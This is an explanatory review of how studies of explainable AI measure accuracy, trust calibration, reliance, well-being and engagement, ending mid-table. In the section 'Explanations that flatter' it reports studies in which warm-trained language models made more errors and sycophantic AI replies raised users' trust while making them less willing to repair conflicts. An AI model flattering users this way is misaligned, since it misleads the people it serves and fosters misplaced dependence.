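# Measuring AI explanations by well-being, trust calibration and sustained engagement

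## What studies of AI explanations measure

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that develops methods and interfaces for telling people why an AI system gave an output, or how far they can rely on it. Researchers call this information an explanation. The need for explanations grew with models such as deep neural networks, which often predict better than simple, readable models but whose inner workings nobody can follow by inspection. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency set up a research programme on the problem, and that LIME appeared in 2016. LIME is an algorithm that explains single predictions of any model by observing how they change when the inputs change slightly.

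Researchers commonly judge an explanation by whether it helps people decide more accurately or work faster. Some now argue that studies should also measure whether people trust the system as much as it deserves, whether they keep using the explanations, and whether the explanations improve their work or their lives.

### The forms an explanation takes

Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a loan of €10,000. A model trained on the bank's past loans predicts that she will fall behind on repayments, a loan officer reads the prediction, and the bank turns her down. The officer's screen or the letter to the applicant could include several kinds of information besides the refusal.

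The most common addition to a prediction is a list of weighted reasons. Feature importance gives each input, or "feature", a share in the prediction. For example, a person's existing debts might count heavily against her, her eight months in her current job a little against her, and her income in her favour. SHAP, a popular way to calculate these shares, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. For images, the same idea produces a saliency map, which colours the regions that weighed most in the prediction, such as a patch of lung on a chest X-ray.

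A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as that the model would have predicted repayment if the applicant had €3,000 less debt. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also uses a declined borrower to illustrate this form. Such an applicant wants to know what she could do differently. Stated confidence is a number, such as a 65 per cent chance of default. It gives no reason for the prediction, but Ma counts it as an explanation because it helps a person decide whether to rely on the prediction. Other systems show similar past cases or an if-then rule.

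Studies have not covered these forms equally. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 82 studies in which people tried out explanations from working AI systems. Of these, 58 used feature importance, including 36 that used nothing else, and eight used counterfactuals. Much of what is known about how explanations affect clinicians therefore comes from studies of weighted lists and coloured images.

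### Three levels of evaluation

In 2017 the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sorted evaluations of explanations into three levels. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the first attempt to standardise such evaluations.

A functionality-grounded evaluation involves no participants; researchers compute properties of the explanation itself. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 expert seminar, single out fidelity and stability. Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. If an explanation attributes a loan refusal to the applicant's debts, a researcher can remove the debt figure from the input and run the model again; if the prediction does not change, the explanation was wrong. Stability means that two applicants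 with nearly identical files and the same result get nearly identical reasons. The seminar's participants wanted these checks done before any user study, which seems right because there is little point in asking people how they like a false explanation. But an accurate list of two hundred weights could pass every check and still be unusable for loan officers.

Human-grounded evaluations test explanations with people doing a simplified task. Volunteers might judge invented loan files, or look at an explanation and guess what the model will output next. Researchers can recruit many volunteers, control what each one sees, and learn whether people can follow an explanation and how it sways them. But the volunteers are not lenders and lose nothing if a loan goes bad. Their performance is a proxy measure, an easily measured substitute for the outcome of interest, and researchers need separate evidence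 to show whether it predicts what loan officers do at work.

Application-grounded evaluations test explanations with real users doing their real tasks, in this case the bank's own officers deciding on actual applications. Researchers can learn only from these studies whether the bank's decisions improve, or how months of working this way affect the staff. The studies are slow, expensive and harder to interpret. If defaults fall in the year after the bank introduces explanations, the cause may be a better economy or a change in the bank's lending rules.

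Many researchers never test their explanations on people. Mangold and colleagues cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues in which only one paper in five included a test with users. They also cite a survey of 62 papers on explainable agents and robots, in which 97 per cent acknowledged that users need explanations but 41 per cent contained no user evaluation.

### How the outcomes come apart

When a study involves people, researchers have to choose what to record about them, and the possible measures are easy to confuse. Suppose that the bank's model recommends the right decision for 80 of 100 applications, and that two officers, Anna and Ben, each work through all 100.

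Decision accuracy is the share of a person's final decisions, made with AI help, that are correct. Suppose Anna and Ben use the same model on the same cases. Anna follows every recommendation and gets 80 cases right. Ben overrules the model 20 times, correcting a mistake in ten cases and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in the other ten. He keeps 70 of the model's right answers and adds 10 of his own, so he also gets 80 right.

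Anna and Ben rely on the model very differently, however. Reliance is the observable behaviour of following a system's advice, and it is appropriate when a person follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Anna accepted all 20 of the model's errors, which is over-reliance. Ben accepted ten errors and also rejected ten correct recommendations, which is under-reliance. An explanation that stopped Ben from rejecting correct recommendations would raise his score to 90. The same explanation might do nothing for Anna, who does not look at it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people who always follow an accurate system will score well merely by complying.

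Trust is a person's expectation that a system will help them when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Trustworthiness consists of the system's properties, such as accuracy, that would justify that trust. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) insist on the distinction in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* because people often trust systems that do not deserve it and withhold trust from ones that do. Trust calibration is how closely trust matches trustworthiness. If a model is right in 80 of 100 recommendations and Anna believes it is right about four times in five, her trust is very well calibrated. She still passes on all 20 errors, because a correct overall impression does not tell her which recommendations are wrong.

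Reliance is not a substitute measure of trust either. If the bank requires its officers to follow the model, Ben will rely on it whether or not he trusts it. Raees and Papangelis cite recent experiments as evidence that researchers cannot use trust ratings to determine whether people rely on AI appropriately.

Productivity is the amount of work a person does in a given time. Studies usually call it efficiency and measure it in seconds or minutes per decision. Anna is presumably much quicker than Ben, and since they are equally accurate, a bank that measured only accuracy and speed would conclude that she is the better user of the system. The bank might be right as long as nothing changes, but if the model begins to fail on a new kind of applicant, Anna will not notice.

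Accuracy and speed also don't measure the officers' well-being. Well-being is how well a person's life or work is going for them, including mood, stress, satisfaction and sense of purpose. Anna may be glad to be rid of tedious files, or she may feel that a job she was proud of has turned into clicking "confirm", but her accuracy and speed over the hundred decisions would be the same in both cases. Explanations can also affect the applicant's well-being. A refusal that comes with a counterfactual might leave her with a plan, or it might leave her resentful if it names something she cannot change.

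Sustained engagement is continued attention to, or use of, a system or its explanations over weeks or months. A user may read the explanations carefully in the first week but have stopped opening them by the third month. A one-afternoon experiment would record only the careful reading. More engagement is not always better, because a user who spends a long time on an explanation may be confused by it.

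Even decision accuracy is harder to measure than the example suggests. Stumpf and colleagues point out that a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A real bank can check only the loans it granted, so it couldn't calculate the thought experiment's figure of 80 in 100.

### What user studies have counted

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' review of healthcare studies gives the most detailed picture of what studies measure in practice. They searched five databases in May 2024 and classified each question, log or score by what it captured, regardless of what the original researchers called it. These are their counts for the main outcomes in a sample of 82 studies.

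| Outcome | Studies | Usual way of measuring it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the model or explanation | 33 | Participants' own ratings |
| Trust | 30 | Participants' own ratings |
| Usefulness | 25 | Participants' own ratings |
| Performance (correct decisions) | 23 | Comparison with the right answer |
| Confidence in one's own decision | 22 | Participants' own ratings |
| Cognitive load (mental effort) | 20 | Workload questionnaires |
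| Intention to use the system | 15 | Participants' own ratings |
| Efficiency | 12 | Timing, or ratings of speed |
| Satisfaction with the system | 11 | Participants' own ratings |
| Curiosity | 3 | Interviews, one usage log |
| Willingness to hand over control | 2 | One rating, one interview study |
| Well-being | No category | |

More of the healthcare studies asked about understanding and trust than scored anyone's decisions, and only 12 looked at speed, although it is very easy to record. The complaint that researchers care only about accuracy and speed therefore does not quite fit these numbers. The studies are weak in how they measured human outcomes and in which ones they left out.

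Seventeen studies measured understanding only by asking participants how well they had understood, and only a handful tested them. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues call this surprising, because earlier studies had found that people overestimate their own understanding. Asking an officer whether the reasons are clear gives quite different evidence from asking what the model would do with the next file.

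The reviewers counted only two studies as measuring "reliance" because they defined it as a person's willingness to give the machine control of a task. Ten other studies tracked how often participants agreed with the AI, or how far their judgements moved after they had seen its output or explanation. The reviewers classified these as measuring the explanation's persuasive power. Under the behavioural definition, most of the ten did measure reliance, but most did not check whether the advice that moved people was correct. One study of physiotherapy assessment did, by counting how often participants accepted wrong outputs and rejected right ones.

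Almost none of the measures in these studies can be reinterpreted as measures of well-being. The closest is in the same physiotherapy study, which asked participants whether they had felt insecure, discouraged and stressed while using the system. The reviewers coded the answer as cognitive load. In the review, satisfaction means satisfaction with the system, not with one's work. The reviewers started from a fixed list of properties that did not include well-being. When they found questions the list did not cover, they added categories such as confidence and intention to use, but they never added one for well-being. Only three of the 82 studies examined how people who had experienced the condition in question responded to explanations.

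The studies measure sustained engagement little better. The reviewers include a study of GutGPT, a chatbot for clinicians, under curiosity. Teams in that study sent an average of 3.9 queries when deciding on a care plan and 2.4 when assessing risk. These counts record real behaviour and show where the clinicians wanted more information, but they cover only activity within a test and do not show whether anyone would still be asking questions a month later.

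Most of the 82 studies could not have measured anything lasting. They tested prototypes, usually at a single point in time, with an average of 34.5 participants. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, which the reviewers consider too few to support meaningful conclusions. They suggest that reliance, as they define it, is so rare partly because it develops through repeated use, which a single test cannot capture. A single test must also miss sustained engagement and any effect on well-being that outlasts the session.

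Mangold and colleagues reviewed 65 user studies from many fields, including games and consumer products, and they too found that researchers measured trust far more often than most other things. Affect, fun, perceived stress and perceived autonomy each appeared in only one paper, too rarely to be included in the main classification. Their search caused some of this imbalance, because it required every paper to mention cognitive load, trust or engagement, and so favoured studies of trust over studies of well-being. They also found that only 26 of the 65 studies asked participants whether the explanation itself was useful or satisfying, a result that does not depend on the search terms in the same way. Without that question, or a comparison group that sees no explanation, users who report being happy may like the predictions and not care about the explanations.

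Newer studies measure the same outcomes. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated data displays with and without explanations generated by a language model. With explanations, perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and perceived trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports a larger effect on trust in a setting similar to the bank example, where participants made 15 loan decisions with each AI system they tried. Mean trust was 2.98 without an explanation, 3.51 with a basic one and 4.22 with an interactive one.

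Those increases are good only if the systems deserved more trust, which a mean rating doesn't measure. In the loan experiment, the presence of an explanation swayed novices most, while experts' trust was calibrated across the systems they tried, so part of the novices' increase may have been misplaced. In studies summarised in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), explanations by rule or by example often led people to follow predictions, including wrong ones, without significantly improving their performance. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) concludes from an earlier review of 73 papers that trust, understanding, usefulness and performance are related but cannot replace one another.

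### How questionnaires word trust

Much of the evidence comes from trust ratings, so the wording of the questions matters. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues list the questions that the healthcare studies used, and these questions vary widely. One was "Do you trust in AI?", which concerns a whole technology. Another was about one system on one task: whether clinicians trusted an AI assistant to grade spleen injuries correctly. Doctors in a glaucoma study said whether they trusted a predicted test result enough to use it in their decisions, which comes close to asking about reliance. Elsewhere, participants rated whether explanations increase clinicians' trust in machine decisions. A doctor could agree with that as a general opinion without trusting the system in the study.

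In one questionnaire item, participants agreed or disagreed that they trusted the system because it provides interpretations of its results. Someone who trusts the system for another reason, such as its track record, cannot answer this honestly.

A questionnaire has construct validity if it measures the thing it is named after. Researchers establish this by testing the questionnaire before they rely on it, but in this field they seldom do. Mangold and colleagues found that only 4 of 28 trust questionnaires, and 1 in 15 questionnaires on satisfaction with explanations, had been even partly validated. In the healthcare review, most research teams wrote their own questions and almost none reused a question from an earlier study, so a trust score of 4 in one paper cannot be usefully compared with a score of 3 in another.

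The reviewers also define trust differently. Mangold and colleagues define it as users' reliance on the system being accurate, which merges the attitude with the behaviour. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define it as perceived confidence in a system's competence. Visser and colleagues, following older research on trust between people, hold that trust matters only where someone is vulnerable and something is at risk; without risk, a person has confidence instead. If they are right, volunteers who rate an imaginary bank's model with nothing at stake may not be reporting trust.

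Trust, engagement and well-being are harder to measure than accuracy and speed, so a researcher could reasonably measure only accuracy and speed. Surveys of practice cannot show what such a study misses. That requires studies that recorded other outcomes for the same people, or followed them long enough to see a change. If trust, engagement and well-being rise and fall with accuracy, measuring them adds expense but little information. If they vary separately, an explanation can pass the usual tests while leaving its users worse off, or fail those tests while doing users some good.

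## Creative tools and the case for measuring what users gain

When an illustrator asks an AI system for a colour palette, there is no correct answer to check the suggestion against. Speed is also a poor measure, because a long session with a creative tool may mean that the person is immersed in the work, as Ford and Bryan-Kinns point out in *Towards a Reflection in Creative Experience Questionnaire* (2023). Researchers who study explanations in the arts therefore have to decide what benefits an explanation might have besides correct answers and faster work.

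In their short workshop paper *Reflecting Human Values in XAI*, Cox, Djernæs and van Berkel (2025) suggest judging explanations by whether they develop users' abilities, improve their emotional well-being, prompt self-reflection, or improve their self-perception, which includes how capable and accomplished they feel.

### What evaluations of creative tools measure

The four benefits come from *Beyond Productivity* (2025), a literature review by the same three researchers. It covers creativity support tools, such as writing assistants and music software. Cox and colleagues searched the ACM Digital Library, a large collection of computing research, and found 1,241 papers published from 2015 to 2024. One researcher screened them, mainly by title and abstract, and kept 235. Two researchers then read these in full and noted the outcomes each study measured, discussing their coding throughout to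 keep it consistent. They dropped another 62 papers, some for describing their measures too vaguely, and sorted the measures in the remaining 173 into themes.

Unlike the reviewers of healthcare studies, Cox and colleagues used open coding, building their categories from what they found, so they could record well-being wherever a paper had measured it. Of the 173 papers, 155 (90 per cent) measured people's experience of using the tool, and 93 (54 per cent) measured the quality of what they made with it. Only 26 (15 per cent) measured a benefit to the users themselves, and ten of those were studies of children.

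The 15 per cent figure depends on how measures are classified. Cox and colleagues counted enjoyment of a tool and immersion in the task as user experience. Researchers had therefore asked people how they felt more often than the figure suggests, but they had seldom asked whether people were better off afterwards. The review also left out exploratory studies, in which artists may have talked about such benefits without filling in a questionnaire. It did not look at explanations, so the figure describes creative tools in general.

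Thirty-seven of the studies recorded how long people used the tool. Some treated a short time as a sign of efficiency and others treated a long time as a sign of engagement.

### Four benefits and how to test for them

For each benefit, the table gives the number of studies in the review that measured it, a way to test for it, and an example explanation from Cox and colleagues. Some studies measured more than one benefit.

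| Benefit | Studies (of 173) | Test | Example explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing abilities | 13 | Tests of knowledge or creative skill, before and after use | None quoted; they suggest hints and probing questions |
| Emotional well-being | 6 | Questionnaires on mood or stress, before and after use | "Please remember: reference images are guides, not rules!" |
| Self-reflection | 6 | The RiCE or TSRI questionnaire, after use | "Take a moment to reflect on that success to boost your emotional well-being" |
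| Self-perception | 5 | Questionnaires on self-efficacy, before and after use | "Your last five painting sessions have used warm hues", followed by a suggested palette |

Of these, abilities are the easiest to test without asking people to rate themselves. Two studies in the review used the Test for Creative Thinking-Drawing Production, in which a child completes an unfinished drawing within a time limit and researchers score the result. What kind of explanation would help is less clear. A detailed account of why the AI recommended something might teach an artist a lot, but she might learn more from a hint that leaves more of the problem for her to solve. Cox and colleagues describe both possibilities without choosing between them. Their closest evidence is from medicine, where visual explanations helped students who were learning to use ultrasound.

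The review lists instruments for measuring well-being, such as PANAS, on which people rate how strongly they feel various emotions. The workshop paper cites a study in which Gonçalves and colleagues measured the well-being of marginalised young people after daily writing sessions over two weeks. It also cites CounterStress, a system that uses counterfactual explanations to help people plan how to cope with stress. Cox and colleagues intend the reminder about reference images to discourage perfectionism. Some evidence suggests that artists' feelings need attention. In *Exploring Normativity in Stable Diffusion* (2026), people using an image generator often felt frustrated and powerless, and the system added or removed details without explaining why.

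Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can manage a task. The explanation about warm hues links the suggested palette to the painter's own habits, which might help her feel that the picture is still hers. Cox and colleagues have good reason to worry about this, because research they cite found that AI help with writing improved people's performance but lowered their intrinsic motivation.

The workshop paper reports no study of its own, so it does not test any of these explanations on artists. It also does not claim to cover every possible measure. It treats the benefits as connected, so that better self-perception would improve well-being. They could just as well conflict, since a probing question that teaches a painter something might also annoy her. According to the review, researchers need long studies to assess changes in well-being reliably.

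### Two questionnaires about reflection

Cox and colleagues suggest two reflection questionnaires and describe both as validated, which overstates how well one of them has been validated. The other has a different problem.

In the Technology-Supported Reflection Inventory (TSRI), people rate nine statements from 1 to 7 about whether a system gives them insight, lets them explore their data and helps them compare it with other people's. Bentvelzen, Niess and colleagues (2021), in *The Development and Validation of the Technology-Supported Reflection Inventory*, designed it for products such as fitness trackers. To check that it measured reflection, they showed 56 people a fitness dashboard and asked them to answer as if they were Brian, its owner. The average score was 46.9 out of 63 when the dashboard included questions meant to prompt reflection, and 42.0 when it did not. The difference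 was in the expected direction, but participants were only imagining being Brian when they judged whether the dashboard had been a "wake-up call".

The TSRI also fits the arts badly. Several of its statements are about reviewing "my personal data", which a painter may not have. Bentvelzen and colleagues intend the TSRI for comparing designs in the same context and advise against using it as an absolute score of how much people reflect.

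Ford and Bryan-Kinns developed the Reflection in Creative Experience questionnaire (RiCE) to measure reflection during creative work. In its first version, people rate eight statements, such as "I learned many new things about myself during the experience", from 0 to 10. In a trial, 58 people spent two minutes writing a story with one tool and two minutes composing music with another, and 54 of them repeated the exercise a week later. About 60 per cent said that the story tool had made them reflect more, yet the total RiCE scores for the two tools did not differ significantly. Scores on the two statements about self-reflection were higher for the story tool in both weeks. Individual people's scores were only poorly to moderately consistent between the two weeks. Ford and Bryan-Kinns say they "do not claim validity".

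The project's website, *The Reflection in Creative Experience Questionnaire*, now recommends a second version of the questionnaire, still in development, that covers three types of reflection. The site lists average scores of 6.7 for people who used Microsoft Word and 6.8 for people who used Photoshop. The two programs may prompt equal amounts of reflection, or the total score may not be sensitive enough to detect a difference.

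Researchers are already using such measures. In *From Style Replication to Style Exploration* (2026), 16 artists tried two versions of an AI tool for exploring art styles. One version let them choose among elements of a style that the system had analysed. With it, the artists scored 0.96 points higher on the Technology-Supported Reflection Inventory, on a seven-point scale, and 1.00 point higher on creative self-efficacy. This version also gave them more control, so the analysis itself may not explain the gains.

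Ford, Sutskova and colleagues (2026), in *The First Reflection in Creative Experience (RiCE) Workshop*, warn that reflection can turn into a spiral of negative thoughts, particularly when a technology makes people feel judged. Researchers who measured reflection but not mood would count a higher reflection score as a success even when it came from such a spiral.

### The argument beyond the arts

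The case for measuring what happens to users also holds outside art. Buçinca's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Worker-Centric AI for Decision Support*, separates output-centric values of work, such as quality, efficiency and creativity, from human-centric ones, which include workers' skills, their agency, their collaboration with others and the meaning they find in the job. Creativity counts as an output here because it shows in what a person produces. A tool might help someone paint a better picture without improving their skill.

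The argument for broader measurement is that accuracy measures only whether a decision is right, while using a tool also affects the person who decides. A loan officer, for example, may learn from each case or slowly forget how to judge one by herself. Designers improve a tool on the measures they have chosen, so if they don't measure her skill, they will keep a change that adds a point of accuracy even if it weakens that skill.

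The claim about what officers could lose has some support. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) point out that workers who ask a colleague for help usually learn something, whereas people who receive an AI recommendation with an explanation do not seem to. They also cite research linking a sense of competence to motivation and well-being at work. But they concede that nobody had yet studied how this kind of AI support affects competence over the long term.

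In their own experiments, they trained a program to choose which kind of AI help each person would see, and rewarded it either for accurate decisions or for how much people learned. The choice of reward changed the help people got. The accuracy version raised accuracy in both experiments, which had 316 and 964 participants. The learning version produced significantly more learning than the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only among people who don't much enjoy demanding thought.

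Buçinca gives both economic and moral reasons to care about the officer's skill. The economic reason is that tools that support skill and agency are more likely to lead to good performance in the long run. An employer who accepted only this reason could skip the human measures and track output for longer. The moral reason is that the officer's working life matters in itself, and only this kind of reason also applies to someone who paints for pleasure.

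AI use may create extra work for people other than the user. Respondents in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) often received poorly prepared AI-supported work from others, which they then had to check and repair. A survey of only the senders' satisfaction would miss this extra work.

### Whether informing people is enough

One could reply that explanations exist to inform people, and that how people feel about them is a side effect. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) develops the most precise version of this view, valuing an explanation by how much it improves the expected quality of a decision.

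Guo and colleagues' main example is a doctor who must decide whether to order a biopsy. The decision scores 1 for a biopsy on a patient with the disease, 0 for a biopsy on a healthy patient, and 0.5 for no biopsy. They calculate the best average score possible without looking at individual patients, and then the best possible with perfect use of each patient's data, such as a chest X-ray. The difference is the most that an explanation could raise anyone's average score. On hospital data, it was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the first score.

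They also prove that a perfectly rational doctor who already has the data and the AI's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them, because it adds no information. Explanations can help only because real people do not extract everything from the data. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

This may well be the right account of what explanations are for, but their other effects still matter. Drug trials, for example, record side effects such as nausea as well as whether the drug works. In the biopsy example, the score depends only on what the doctor does and whether the patient is ill. Two explanations that lead to the same biopsies therefore get the same score, even if one of them leaves the doctor less able to read an X-ray unaided a year later. The method also requires a fact that determines which decision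 was best, and no such fact exists for the choice of a colour palette.

The objection does count against some of the proposed explanations. "Reference images are guides, not rules" does not explain anything the AI did. If painters felt better after reading it, that would be evidence that encouragement helps them, but it would leave open whether explanations do. To separate the two effects, a study would need one group that sees only the encouragement and another that sees only the reasons.

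### Explanations that flatter

A more serious worry is that designers who try to make users feel good will produce flattery. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) retrained five language models to write more warmly. On factual and medical questions, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals', and the gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. Two models retrained to sound cold did about as well as the originals or better. All five models date from 2024, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones, and the study tested answers rather than explanations of an AI's output. But Cox and colleagues suggest that explanations could be emotionally positive in both style and content, which is close to the warmth that Ibrahim and colleagues trained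 into the models.

Users may not object to AI replies that do harm. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment on hypothetical conflicts between people. Participants rated flattering AI replies 0.63 points higher in quality than other replies, trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again. They also became about two points more convinced that they were in the right and 1.3 points less willing to repair the conflict. The flattering version would have scored higher on trust and satisfaction, despite doing more harm.

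The explanation that prompts an artist to reflect on her success begins with the claim that her recent storyboards used lighting "to powerful effect". If the storyboards were dull, the compliment could still raise her mood and her self-efficacy. Like trust, self-efficacy therefore needs to be checked for accuracy, because how capable a person feels should match how capable she is. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues cite evidence that AI recommendations with explanations can make people overconfident about doing similar tasks later. A study could check for this by asking the artist how capable she feels and having independent judges score a storyboard she made without the tool.

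## Ratings and stand-in tasks compared with real decisions

Researchers can collect ratings, or ask people to guess an AI's output, much more easily than they can check real decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether either method predicts how well people decide with the AI's help.

### Judging the fat on a plate

Their participants looked at 24 photographs of meals. For each meal, the question was whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The researchers simulated the AI and gave it wrong answers for a quarter of the meals.

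The AI gave two kinds of explanation. An inductive explanation showed four photographs of meals that the AI had classed as similar, and people had to work out what those meals implied. A deductive explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Both kinds could reveal the AI's mistakes. For example, one list included avocado and bacon when the plate held apples and beets, and one set of photographs showed that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

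In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people made the decision themselves: 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations. Everyone who saw explanations got photographs for half of the meals and ingredient lists for the other half.

| Measure | Predicting the AI's decision (183 people) | Making the decision (65 people) |
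|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | Photographs 3.55, ingredients 3.40 | Photographs 3.44, ingredients 3.68 |
| Trusted more | Photographs (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Preferred | Photographs (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Correct answers overall | 64% with both | No significant difference |
| Correct answers when the AI made a mistake | Photographs 40%, ingredients 41% | Photographs 63%, ingredients 48% |

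A designer who relied on the prediction task would have chosen the photographs, which people liked less once they had decisions to make. Asking those people instead would have led the designer to choose the ingredient lists, and users would then have caught fewer of the AI's errors.

Both kinds of explanation helped. People got 46 per cent of answers right without the AI, 68 per cent with only its recommendations, and 74 per cent with explanations as well. The AI by itself also scored about 74 per cent.

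The reversal in trust involved small differences of 0.15 and 0.24 points on a five-point scale. The result about errors is based on only about three wrong recommendations per person for each kind of explanation. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The experiments also differed in more than the task, because only the people predicting the AI's decision knew the true fat content.

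They also asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to make the decisions in a laboratory while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the photographs and ten found them easier to understand. Although these people were doing the real task, their preferences matched those of the people who had only predicted the AI's decision.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the pattern. People predicting the AI's decision had to study the explanation, and they favoured the photographs, which they rated as less demanding. People making their own decisions could accept the recommendation without studying the explanation, so they may have skipped the ingredient lists and taken their detail as a sign that the AI was competent. Talking about each decision would have made the laboratory participants study the explanations too. This is plausible, but the online experiments did not record how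 closely anyone read an explanation.

### Later tests of predictions and ratings

Researchers still ask people to predict an AI's answers, now often with language models that explain themselves. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), participants saw a model's answer to a yes/no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and then predicted its answer to a variant, such as one about a sports car. Seeing the model's explanation helped people predict correctly, and it also helped other language models that did the same task. How much it helped depended on how the researchers wrote the variants and on who was predicting. The average gain was about 31 percentage points for a weaker language model and 15 for a stronger one, which could already predict many answers without the explanation. The result therefore depends partly on the test,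 and it doesn't show whether the explanations would help people make decisions.

Ratings have continued to diverge from performance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solving visual puzzles got 24.6 per cent right alone and between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent with an AI's prediction. Adding explanations, heat maps or stated probabilities produced no detectable gain, but people rated the probabilities as clearer than the explanations. *Perceived System Predictability* cites comparative work in which people's ratings of a system's explainability correlated strongly with trust but only modestly with accuracy.

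### Explanations that contain no information

In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues showed that people will accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience. They called such information "placebic", after the placebo pill. A placebic explanation of an AI's output is worded like a reason but gives the user no new information.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared empty and useful explanations. Its 189 participants chose the age at which fictional Americans should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money over their lives. They practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each one. A third received no explanation. Another third received an empty, or "placebic", one, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most in the long run. The rest received what the researchers call an actionable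 explanation, for example that this person will live long and so should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then did ten new cases without help.

In the test, people who had seen actionable explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years per choice, compared with 2.87 years for people who had seen no explanations and 3.05 for people who had seen placebic ones. The difference between actionable and placebic explanations was statistically significant. Compared with no explanation, actionable explanations did not significantly reduce the error, but people who had seen them earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy.

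Participants rated their satisfaction with the AI on a seven-point scale, and the ratings of the two groups that had seen explanations were within half a point of each other. A developer using only these ratings could not have told the useful explanations from the empty ones.

Shymanski and colleagues conclude that satisfaction ratings cannot be relied on alone, and their data support this for satisfaction with the AI. People also rated how well the practice had prepared them and how much the explanations had helped, but the researchers could not establish whether the two groups differed or were the same on these ratings. People who made smaller errors gave higher ratings on both questions, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.32. Questions about usefulness may therefore be more informative than questions about enjoyment. But participants answered them after the test, which had shown them their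 error and bonus for every choice, so they may have been rating their own scores. Asking before the test would have avoided this.

### Formulas compared with ratings

Some researchers score explanations with formulas, without participants. For a counterfactual explanation, "sparsity" counts how many inputs it changes and "proximity" adds up the sizes of the changes. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven such metrics with people's ratings. They selected 85 counterfactuals for models that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, estimated people's obesity levels or predicted heart disease. Each of 167 participants rated 12 of them on whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

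Across all 85 counterfactuals, only one of the seven metrics, the "trust score", correlated significantly with the combined rating. Despite its name, it measures how much closer the altered case lies to training examples of its new class than to examples of any other class. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.31, which accounts for about 9 per cent of their variation. The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in size.

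The pattern also changed with the subject. For mushrooms, several metrics, including sparsity and proximity, correlated negatively with some of the ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, the correlations were mostly positive, and for heart disease none was significant. Liedeker and colleagues infer that people wanted small changes in the mushroom cases and fuller explanations in the obesity cases. However, 1 was the best rating on their scale and 4 the worst, and they do not mention reversing it, so the actual preferences may be the opposite. Even the best type of statistical model combining the metrics predicted the ratings worse, on average, than guessing the mean.

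With only 25 to 30 explanations per subject, the study could reliably detect only large correlations (about 0.5 or more). It shows that none of these formulas is a close substitute for asking people, but not that the formulas are wrong and the ratings right. The participants had no decision to make, and in the fat-content experiments people's preferences changed once they had one. Neither the formulas nor the questions covered whether a person could act on the suggested change.

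### Language models in place of participants

A newer way to save money is to replace participants with language models. *ConSim* (2025) did this to compare explanations at a scale impractical with people and to help identify which human studies would be worth running. In November 2026, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley published *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, a broader proposal for multimodal models, which accept images as well as text.

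The first step is to define what an explanation should achieve. Under each definition, a person uses the explanation and the researcher scores what changes as a result. The value of an explanation ξ is M(ξ) = E[φ(X⁺)], where X⁺ is the AI, the person or the two together after the person has used the explanation. The function φ is the score, such as accuracy, and E is the average over people and AI systems. Researchers can apply the same definitions to human participants.

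For each of the proposal's five purposes, Kenny and colleagues adapted a published human study, ran it on 14 models and compared the results with the human ones. The table gives the average rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Purpose | What the metric scores | Human study adapted | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
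| Improving a model | The AI's performance after a person has used the explanation to improve it | Health professionals adjusting the training data of a diabetes model | 0.57 |
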